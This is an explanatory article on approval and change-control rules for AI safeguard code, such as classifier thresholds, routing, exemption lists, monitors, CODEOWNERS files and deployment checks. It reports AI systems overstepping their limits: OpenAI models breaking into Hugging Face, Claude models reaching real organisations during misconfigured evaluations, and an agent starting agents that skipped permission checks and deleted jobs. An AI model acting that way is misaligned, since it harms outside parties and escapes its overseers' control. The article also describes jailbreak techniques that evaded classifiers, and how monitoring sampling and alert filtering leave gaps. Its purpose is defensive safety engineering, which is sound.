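# Approval requirements for changes to safety-critical code in AI companies

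## What change control is and why AI companies apply it to safeguards

Change control is an organisation's procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, releasing and recording changes to a system. Banks, aircraft makers and most large software companies have some version of it. AI companies apply it to their safeguards, meaning any code, prompt, model or setting meant to prevent or detect harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. Usually, a change to a safeguard cannot go live until someone other than its author has approved it on the record. Outsiders cannot easily judge how consistently AI companies do this, because most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own statements.

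### One number in a classifier

Suppose an AI company runs a classifier, a smaller model that reads conversations and scores how likely they are to help somebody make a chemical weapon. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the chemical weapons treaty. An engineer notices that the classifier is blocking homework questions too. She can make it less strict by editing one number.

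Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the number works in Anthropic's system. The classifier produces a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Easing the safeguard therefore means *raising* the threshold, although people speak loosely of lowering it. With $s$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold, two rates matter:

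$$\text{false-positive rate} = P(s > \tau \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{true-positive rate} = P(s > \tau \mid \text{harmful})$$

Raising $\tau$ can only lower both of them or leave them unchanged. Fewer students are refused, and more weapons requests may get through.

The engineer has a real complaint. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has PhD-level questions. She still shouldn't just fix the problem, mostly because she can't see all the effects of her change. Refused students complain, so she will see the benefit within a day, but somebody who gets useful help with a nerve agent won't complain, so she may never see the harm.

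A reviewer can ask the person proposing a new threshold how it changes the true-positive rate and which test data she used to measure it. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for two classifiers, one reading the user's input and one the model's output, by testing many pairs of values. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Changing either threshold by hand undoes this balance between detection and false positives, without anyone having decided to give it up.

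The reviewer might also doubt that the test figures will hold in use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter that would send 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 750 if the true rate turned out to be 1.5%. The share of attacks caught could presumably differ from the test figure too. Or the reviewer might think the threshold is the wrong thing to change. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on hard chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, and their early experiments suggested that retraining on more kinds of harmless topics also helped. Both take longer than changing the threshold, but neither has to weaken protection to allow more homework help.

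The case for change control does not assume bad intent. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The edit told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the edit would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, which they could do because xAI let them read the prompt. Users normally cannot see changes to a classifier threshold.

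Still, the engineer's request should not sit in a queue for weeks. If she is right, the classifier wrongly refuses chemistry questions every day she waits. The same rule also covers changes that tighten the classifier, and a colleague who wants to make one when a new jailbreak starts circulating needs an answer the same day.

### From edit to running system

Her change follows a process that most software teams would recognise. She starts a *branch*, a separate version of the code, and edits the threshold there, leaving the main version untouched. Then she opens a *pull request*, which proposes her changes for review before they join the main version. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, says that working this way lets colleagues catch problems early, comment on specific lines and leave a history of what changed and why.

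When a change adjusts a threshold, the reviewer may see only a single altered digit. Nobody can judge a safeguard from that, so the change request has to include the evidence. The software company GitLab's *Change Management Policy*, published in its staff handbook, calls for the reason for the change, its expected impact, the testing procedure and a plan for reversing it if it goes wrong.

*Tests* run automatically on the pull request. Ordinary tests check that the program still works. For a classifier, the more informative tests rerun it on stored jailbreaks and stored harmless questions and report how often it misclassifies each. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the *merge* joins the branch to the main version. The *build* turns that source code into a package that servers can run, and *deployment* puts the package on the servers that handle real users. A change to a threshold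 may not need a build, because many systems keep such values in a configuration file or settings panel that the servers read directly. This is convenient, but an approval rule written for code can easily fail to cover these settings.

Deployment can happen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a later version of Anthropic's system in *shadow deployment*, in which a new classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect on users. The test showed, before full deployment, that the classifier would flag 0.05% of that traffic.

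The last step, if needed, is *reversal*, which means restoring the previous version. Reversing a threshold change can take minutes, and it almost completely fixes a wave of false refusals. It helps much less when the change has let harmful answers through, because an answer about nerve agents can't be taken back once it has been sent. This is the main reason to require approval before release and not only a review afterwards.

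A safeguard can fail even when its threshold is correct. During the public attack programme that Sharma and colleagues ran on a prototype, one participant seemed to have beaten the system entirely. The classifier had flagged the content, but an error in the surrounding code let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. An approval rule that covered only the classifier and its threshold would not have applied to the code that contained the error.

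### Sign-off, separation of duties and "immutable" code

*Sign-off* is recorded approval of a change by someone who has the authority to approve it and did not write it. It normally comes just before the merge. GitLab also requires that someone else review any edits a reviewer makes, and that any work done after approval be approved again. Without the second requirement, a company can deploy a different threshold from the one it approved.

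*Separation of duties* is the broader principle that no single person should hold every power needed to carry something through. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes it to reduce the risk that an insider could do deliberate harm without an accomplice. The catalogue also applies the principle beyond approval, so that the staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its audit. A company can require sign-off without separating duties, for example if an engineer can bypass sign-off by granting herself approval rights or pushing a new value straight to the servers.

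xAI ran into this gap in May 2025, three months after the first episode, when Grok began bringing up South African race relations. According to the company statement that VentureBeat carried, a prompt change had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI's existing review process for such changes "was circumvented". The company promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. So by then a rule existed, and someone had found a way past it. Repository rules that block an unapproved merge close the most obvious route.

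*Protected code* is code, prompts, configuration or training environments that nobody can change without a specified approval. People sometimes call it "immutable", but in practice they mean that it can be changed only by a stated procedure. Safeguards such as classifiers need to change, whereas transcripts of AI agents' activity should be truly immutable because they record the past. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping such transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them later, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. GitLab's policy is itself an example of protected code. Anyone can contribute to the document, but a *code owner*, the person or team whose approval is required for changes to particular files, has to approve or merge each contribution. The procedure usually includes an *emergency override*, a logged route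 for urgent changes. GitLab's version lets the change go out first and requires approval within a set period afterwards.

Much of change control predates its use in software. Makers of aircraft and medical devices, and operators of nuclear plants, have to know exactly which version of each part they tested and which one is in service. Keeping track of this is called *configuration management*. Under NIST's text on controlling changes, reproduced on CSF Tools' *CM-3* page, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal, approves or rejects it with security in mind, and keeps records. The Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(4)* gives an example from space flight in which one engineer proposes a software patch and another official validates its security impact and signs off before anyone packages it for upload. Financial controls contributed the practice of dividing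 authority, so that one person enters a payment and another releases it. Software companies tend to encounter both traditions through general security standards, and GitLab traces its own policy to three of these standards.

### A standing requirement is not a freeze

A standing approval requirement has no end date and allows changes to continue as long as each one is approved. A *freeze* is a period in which no changes to a stated part of the system are allowed, apart from listed exceptions. Under a standing requirement, the engineer's new threshold goes out as soon as the right person approves it, whereas a freeze would delay it until the period ends, however good her evidence is.

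News about AI companies "pausing" things can blur the distinction. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from automatically scored tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes both this temporary stop and a standing monitoring rule. Under the rule, when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI spent the two weeks hardening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, so its safeguards were probably changing faster than usual. The stop was not a code freeze, since freezing safeguard code would have blocked the repairs that the pause was meant to allow.

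Standing requirements can also apply to whole models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. Such reviews govern when a model advances but don't determine who may edit a classifier threshold after release.

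### Why the protected part keeps changing

*Iterative development* means releasing a version, watching what happens and fixing the problems in the next version. AI companies rely on it for safeguards because they cannot know for certain in advance how often a safeguard will miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones. Attackers invent new prompts after release, and users ask harmless questions that nobody thought to test.

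Anthropic's classifiers show how much a safeguard can change. Their training data, thresholds and architecture all changed within about a year. Sharma and colleagues invited attacks on a prototype that prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of traffic on the company's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Their improved method, applied to the same written rules, brought the false-positive rate to about 1.74%. Further testing revealed two ways around the classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking fragments, such as functions in a codebase, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt the system around a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. These are Anthropic's own measurements, though it had no obvious reason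 to publicize the unfavorable 44% figure.

The closest public parallel to the engineer's problem comes from biology. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false positives but accepted them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on routine anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions like those medical students face, but cautions that external testing cannot establish whether the documented classifier caused them.

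In August Anthropic announced a fix. Over "several weeks" its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules, taken comments from internal and external experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic does not say who approved the new version or how long approval took. An extra day of review would barely delay a project of that size, but requiring one for every small threshold adjustment would slow those changes considerably.

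## Deciding which code is protected

An approval rule covers only the items a company has listed, so the company has to decide what to list. A classifier threshold is an easy choice because it is obviously a safeguard. A list of customer accounts, a network setting or a line of code that sorts incoming requests can matter just as much but is easier to overlook. Several of the failures that AI companies have disclosed since 2025 began with items like these.

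### The kinds of safeguard

A bad change to an input or output classifier lets harmful material through or blocks large amounts of harmless material. A bad change to a system prompt affects every conversation that uses the prompt, and it can take effect within minutes because it needs no retraining.

An exemption list names the customers or staff to whom a safeguard does not apply. Companies have good reasons to keep one. Anthropic, for example, lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. Its plans from October 2024, still posted on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's published rules for severe risks), make this access depend on how trustworthy a partner is and what it wants the model for (Anthropic, 2026). A mistaken entry on the list removes the classifier entirely for that account, which is a bigger change than most threshold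 adjustments, but the classifier's test results won't change.

Monitors read activity after it has happened, often only a sample of it, so the sampling rate is itself a safeguard setting. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest account of its own risks, lists the rates for a monitor on Anthropic's internal traffic. The monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful tool calls (actions that an AI agent takes in other software, such as deleting a file) from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If an agent makes $n$ harmful calls and the monitor samples each independently at rate $q$, the chance that it reads at least one is

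$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

This monitor has about a 94% chance of checking at least one of ten calls if it samples 25% of them, and about a 2% chance if it samples 0.2%. A second monitor covers some of the same traffic, so the real chances are higher. Still, an engineer who cut the rate from 25% to 0.2% to save computing costs would nearly disable this monitor by editing one number.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment for running code, and its network settings determine what that code can reach. A mistake in either can turn a simulated attack into a real one. Anthropic said in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

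RL environments and their scoring rules shape what a model learns, and restoring an old scoring rule doesn't undo that learning. The same is true of other training data. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that quotes the company's text, describes a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Because of a bug, the model was trained on all of its turns in the dataset, so it learned to behave badly as well as to report it. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the dataset was introduced.

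Evaluation code is easy to leave off the list because users never encounter it. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. If an edit makes the grader too lenient, a dangerous model can look safe, and so can any later change whose approval relies on the same tests.

The approval rules belong on the list too. An engineer who can edit the file that names code owners can remove the classifier from it, then change the classifier without asking anyone. Written policies raise a similar problem, because revising one can change which safeguards a model needs without anyone touching the code. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version better tracked the threat it had in mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters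 off* (2026) reports that the old threshold referred to AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

### From a hazard to a list of files

The quickest way to draw the boundary is to go through the code repository and protect every folder that a safety team owns. This misses whatever those folders depend on. It is more reliable to start from the harm:

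1. Describe a hazard specifically enough to say who would cause it and how they would reach the model.
2. List the safeguards that should stop them.
3. For each safeguard, trace everything that has to work: the code that sends it traffic, the settings it reads, the data behind it, the code that acts on its verdict and the records it leaves.
4. Rank these components by how much harm a fault could do, whether reversing the change would repair that harm, and whether another safeguard would catch the fault.

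For the ranking, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* offers a starting point by dividing risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In its August 2026 Risk Report the company adds a third factor when it assesses the risk of its models acting against their instructions or principles. The same formula works for code changes:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{fault}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{fault}] \times \text{fraction of harm left unmitigated}$$

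thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but questions whether anyone could measure the terms. Nobody has good estimates of them for a line of routing code either, so sorting components into a few groups makes more sense than calculating a score for each. The third factor needs particular care. Two safeguards count as separate layers only if one fault can't disable both.

### Working through the weapons classifier

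One hazard is a person getting sustained help from a model in making a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, had four layers of protection against this kind of misuse: controls on who gets which level of access, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of answers afterwards, and procedures for detecting new jailbreaks and responding quickly.

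Other code runs before and after the real-time classifier. A request arrives from a chat app, a customer's software or an internal tool. *Routing code* reads the request's labels, such as the account and product it came from, and decides which model will answer and which classifiers will check the exchange. If the weapons classifier flags an answer, other code cuts it off, and separate code records the flag so that staff can investigate.

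Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that the routing code sends to the classifier. If the classifier is equally accurate on all of them,

$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{harmful}) = r \times \text{true-positive rate}$$

If the classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and 90% of harmful requests reach it ($r = 0.9$), the company blocks 85.5% of them. For an attacker who finds a route around the classifier, $r$ is zero and the classifier's accuracy makes no difference. Tests that rerun the classifier on stored jailbreaks will not detect this problem, because they feed the prompts to it directly and so measure the true-positive rate while assuming $r = 1$.

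A reasonable ranking of the components might look like this:

| Component | What a bad change could do | Would reversal repair the harm? | Would another layer catch it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing code and the flags it reads | Whole groups of users bypass the classifier | No, harmful answers are already out | Only if logging works independently | Protected, with the strictest approval |
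| Threshold and choice of classifier version | More harmful answers get through everywhere | No | Later monitoring may catch some | Protected |
| Code that cuts off flagged answers | Users receive text that the classifier flagged | No | The flag is still on record | Protected |
| Logging of flags | Staff cannot see attacks or investigate them | No, the missing records never existed | Probably not | Protected |
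| Exemption list | One account goes unfiltered | No | Yes, if logging continues for that account | Approval and an end date for each entry |
| Test prompts and grading code | A weak classifier passes its tests | No, earlier approvals relied on them | Outside attack testing may | Protected |
| Classifier training data | The next version performs worse | Yes, if tests stop it before release | Yes, the tests | Ordinary review |
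| Wording of the refusal message | Users get confused | Yes | It hardly matters | Ordinary review |

Logging ranks high even though it doesn't block anything, because the monitoring and jailbreak-response layers depend on it. Training data ranks surprisingly low because a new classifier has to pass tests before anyone releases it. A company that protects the tests and the release step can therefore let its staff experiment with the data, though data that introduced a weakness the tests don't cover would still be dangerous.

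### Anthropic's contractor traffic

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that this traffic included about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. ai.rud.is and thezvi give the same figures from their own readings of the August Risk Report. The traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of anything they would have flagged, so the usual reviews had no records of it to find.

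An approval rule for the classifier's code would not have prevented this, because it happened without any change to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that its previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The mistake was therefore in the first step of the method, working out who could reach the model. The vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with it. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic now thinks that someone trying to make a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

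The company later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but it relies heavily on Sonnet 5's ability to recognise dangerous biology, because staff would not have read a harmful conversation that the model missed. Anthropic also corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed.

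The missing classifiers also made a separate incident worse. A few contractors exploited a flaw in one of the platforms to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block its answers.

Treating the internal-use flag as an exemption would have required someone to approve its use on each platform. They might have approved it anyway, thinking of contractors as internal users. Separate settings for blocking and logging would have been a better protection, because the classifiers would have kept logging what they flagged even while blocking nothing.

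### OpenAI's unmonitored runs

OpenAI ranked its activities by risk, but one of its judgements was wrong. In July 2026 a group of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier RL training. The company considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

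The Next Web reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a difficult problem for any method that ranks by severity. People who believe a model can't escape its sandbox will see an evaluation there as low-risk and leave it unmonitored, which makes them less likely to learn that they were wrong.

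OpenAI's new rule requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. For its more capable model, Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. This boundary is sounder than a list of risky projects because it includes new evaluations automatically. But somebody still has to judge how capable a new model is before its first run, and that judgement went wrong in July. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, with large variation between workloads.

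Anthropic found a similar but smaller gap. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was neither logging nor monitoring that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks. One of these deleted many other jobs, which is how staff noticed the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is points out that the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

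### Grok's upstream code

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI had promised in May to prevent unreviewed changes to the chatbot's prompt, but it attributed this incident to a different part of the system. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update the night before to an "upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the chatbot replies, had introduced deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The instructions were live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

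Czopek (2025) offered a competing explanation in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written before xAI's account came out. The article pointed to a change in Grok's public system prompt over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. However, Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that wording xAI blamed for the episode did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. The instructions may have come from somewhere else, or the published history may have been incomplete, since xAI updated it by hand. Both changes may have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did.

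On either account, all the text that reached the model needed protection. A rule that covered only the prompt file would not apply to a program that added old instructions to it. xAI could have checked for this by assembling the complete text just before release and comparing it with the approved version. Willison suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

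Several of these cases involved leftover settings. xAI's problem involved deprecated instructions, and the agents on Anthropic's cluster were following legacy ones. thezvi also quotes Anthropic's admission that it had misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data. The filters failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Approval applies when somebody makes a change, so it won't catch a setting that is already wrong, or one that becomes wrong as a company takes on new users and builds more capable models. Companies therefore need to repeat the tracing from time to time, and certainly before they open a new route to a model.

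### Too narrow and too wide

Protecting everything that a safeguard depends on could cover most of a large company's code, because routing relies on shared components for accounts, networking and storage that other teams edit constantly. Suppose the people who approve safeguard changes have 20 hours a week to review them. With ten changes, they have two hours for each. If a wider boundary brings in 500, they have less than two and a half minutes for each, and the ten important changes are hard to pick out from the rest. Engineers who tire of waiting for approval may also start putting settings in places the rule doesn't cover.

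Anthropic's monitoring is a rough comparison, since it deals with alerts rather than code changes. Its staff manually review about 50 agent transcripts a week, so the company first filters what its monitors flag. According to thezvi, the filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Approvers who have far more changes than they can read must also filter, and will probably do so less systematically.

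A company can test for both errors. To find out whether the boundary is too narrow, it can review a random sample of changes outside the boundary for any that could have weakened a safeguard. It can also send known harmful test requests through every route to the model, including contractor platforms and internal tools, and check that the classifier blocks each one and leaves a record. If Anthropic had done this on its feedback platforms in May 2025, it would very likely have found the gap straight away. In a related argument, thezvi says that no activity should be completely exempt from monitors, however harmless it looks.

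The company can check whether the boundary is too wide by looking at how approvers have handled past changes. If they have approved several hundred changes to a component without questioning one, either the component doesn't need protection or nobody is reading the changes. A careful review of a sample by someone else should show which.

Sometimes the best solution is to rearrange the code. If one small module decides whether a request goes to the classifier, and sends everything there unless an approved exemption applies, the company can protect that module and leave most of the surrounding system to ordinary review. The work takes time, and a fault in the module would affect all traffic. But the module would be short enough for approvers to understand, and they would be much less likely to overlook an exemption for 50,000 contractors.

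## How the approval rule is enforced, from the repository to the running system

Once a company has listed the classifier threshold as protected code, it needs software that blocks unapproved changes to it. Otherwise the rule depends on every engineer remembering and choosing to follow it. Some checks run in the repository and control what can join the main version of the code, while others run later and control what can be deployed to the servers. If a company has only repository checks, its servers can end up running a different threshold from the one reviewers approved.

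### The owner of the file

The engineer who wants to raise the threshold has to edit one line of a file. On GitHub, a text file called CODEOWNERS determines who owns that file. Her company's version might look like this:

```
*                          @lab/engineering
/safeguards/               @lab/safeguards-team
/config/thresholds.yaml    @lab/safeguards-team
/prompts/                  @lab/safeguards-team
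/.github/                  @lab/approval-rules
```

Each line pairs a file pattern with an owner. If several lines match the same file, the last one applies, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. The asterisk in the first line matches every file, so the engineering team owns whatever the later lines don't assign. Moving that line to the bottom would, without deleting any rule, make engineering the owner of the threshold and the prompts too.

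When the engineer opens her pull request, GitHub compares the files she changed with this list and requests a review from the safeguards team. The request doesn't block the merge unless an administrator has turned on a separate setting that requires a code owner's approval. GitHub reads the list from the branch she wants to merge into, not from her own branch, so she can't make herself the owner in the pull request that needs approval.

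Small mistakes in the file can quietly remove protection. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access to the repository. Paths are case sensitive, so a rule for `/Prompts/` doesn't cover `/prompts/`. GitHub highlights errors for anyone who opens the file, but a valid rule can still point to a folder the company no longer uses. An automatic test could catch both problems by looking up the owner of every protected file and failing if any owner is wrong.

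When one line names two teams, approval from either is enough, so a company that wants both its safeguards team and its security team to approve a new threshold needs a further check.

### The protected branch

A *protected branch* is a version of the code, usually the main one, that GitHub lets people change only under set conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that once an administrator requires reviews, collaborators can change the branch only through a pull request with the required number of approvals. By default, GitHub also blocks *force pushes*, which overwrite a branch's history and could replace approved changes with unapproved ones.

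GitHub can automatically cancel an approval whenever the proposed change differs from what the reviewer saw, for example if a reviewer approves raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 and the engineer then changes 0.55 to 0.65. A looser setting keeps old approvals but requires the latest edit to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub presents the looser setting as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends the stricter one for teams worried about people adding unapproved content. For a threshold, the stricter setting makes more sense because reviewing one changed number again takes little time.

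In its *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency requires both settings, at least one approval, and a ban on bypassing pull requests, but it leaves review by code owners optional. Optional review by code owners may be reasonable for ordinary public-health software, but for a safeguard it would let a colleague who has never worked on the classifier approve its new threshold.

GitHub can also block a merge until the automatic tests pass. But it counts a required test as passed if the result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", and anyone with write access can set that result unless the company specifies which app must report it. So the company should name the app that runs the stored jailbreaks, and make sure those tests run whenever the threshold changes.

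*Signed commits* only help verify who made a change. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a contributor signs it with a private cryptographic key. If the branch requires signatures, GitHub rejects commits without a verified one. This makes it harder to submit work under a colleague's name and helps investigators afterwards. But a valid signature isn't evidence that the new threshold is sensible, and somebody who steals the key can sign with it.

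Enforcement depends on the hosting platform working as described. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that pull requests would no longer combine approvals. Until then, a change could in some circumstances reach a branch that required review without having its own approved pull request. Even a company with correct settings would have had this gap.

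### What an outsider can learn from the source record

These settings are useful inside the company, but a customer or auditor can't see from the finished software which of them were on. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification for producing that kind of evidence. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added a Source Track covering how people write, review and manage source code. Its four levels build on one another, and SLSA's *Source* sets out the requirements for each:

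| Source level | What the company has to do | What an outsider could learn about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | The exact version of the file behind a release |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and issue a record for each new version | Who changed the threshold, and when |
| 3 | Enforce its own technical rules continuously and record them | Which company rules applied at the time |
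| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | That nobody changed it alone |

Level 4 comes closest to the sign-off AI companies need. The two people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, and they must approve the final version. Their approval applies only in its original context, so moving a reviewed threshold from a test branch to the main branch generally requires another review. The reviewers must be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do. Showing the old and new numbers might meet that requirement, even without the error rates a reviewer needs.

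The specification allows a company to exempt a "trusted robot", an automated program that is authorized to act in defined situations and whose identity and code no single person can influence alone. One of its examples is a program that copies code between repositories. An AI company might want to exempt a program that retunes classifier thresholds every night. Every threshold change would then skip human review, so the important approval would be the one that granted the exemption.

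### From the merge to the server

The merged threshold doesn't affect users until it is built into a package and deployed. If engineers could build the package on their own laptops, it might contain something no reviewer had seen.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, dated May 2024, describes in detail the company's solution for Borg, the system that runs most of its software. The paper is mainly about stopping employees, or attackers with stolen employee accounts, from reaching user data while acting alone. It doesn't discuss AI safeguards, but the mechanism would work just as well for a classifier.

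Google's build system runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who use it. For each package, it produces a signed record, called *provenance*, that lists the source code, other software and settings used in the build. The record also contains a cryptographic *hash* of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.

The deployment check comes next. Each service at Google has an identity, which it needs in order to read data or communicate with other services, and a policy stating what code may use that identity. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller asks Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy. If it doesn't, the controller withholds the credentials and the job doesn't start. This happens even if the person submitting it has permission to deploy software. In simplified form, the servers should run a package $b$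 with settings $c$ only if

$$\text{signature on } R \text{ is valid} \;\wedge\; H(b) = h_R \;\wedge\; v_R \in A \;\wedge\; c \in A$$

where $R$ is the build record, $H(b)$ is the hash of the package that arrived, $h_R$ is the hash in the record, $v_R$ is the source version that the record names, and $A$ is the set of versions and settings that have passed review. If our engineer alters the package after the build, the hashes no longer match. If she builds from her own branch, $v_R$ isn't in $A$. If she starts the right package with a different threshold typed on the command line, $c$ isn't in $A$.

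The third condition is weaker than it looks because, by default, Google's policy requires that the code come from a specified place in its repository, which, Google writes, "generally implies" that it has undergone review. The deployment check therefore has largely the same strengths and weaknesses as the repository checks. If an administrator merges a change without review, the build system will record it and the servers will accept it.

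A company can reduce this dependence by requiring several independent signatures. Google Cloud, which sells a version of the system, gives the example of a policy requiring a central build, a vulnerability scan and sign-off from quality engineers. An attacker who took over the scanner would still have to get past the other two checks. For a classifier, one of the signatures could come from the system that runs the jailbreak tests, so that no version could go live without a recorded result.

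Google also allows exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies, and a few services can opt out of blocking if they justify it. Changes that outside developers make to third-party code often don't go through the same review controls. Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", so it uses other controls there, which it doesn't specify. That exception probably makes sense for a researcher testing fifty versions of a model in a week. An AI company that copied it would need to be careful about what it counted as an experiment, since a safety classifier is also machine learning code.

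Approvals can also go out of date. A classifier version that passed review in March still has a valid record in October, even if attackers have since learned to beat it. The company can therefore reverse a bad change quickly, because the previous version will pass the check immediately, but someone could also bring back a weak version without a new review. Google rechecks running jobs against their current policies at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if one no longer complies. A company could retire old classifiers the same way, by updating the policy to exclude them. New deployments of those versions would then fail, and the daily check would find any copies still running.

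### Settings that people can edit live

None of these checks covers a threshold that the servers read from a settings panel, a system prompt that they fetch from a database, or a *feature flag*, which turns part of a program on or off without a new build.

Engineers build software this way so that they can tighten the classifier immediately when a new jailbreak is spreading, without waiting an hour for builds. But a mistaken change takes effect just as fast, often without the staged release that a new package would get.

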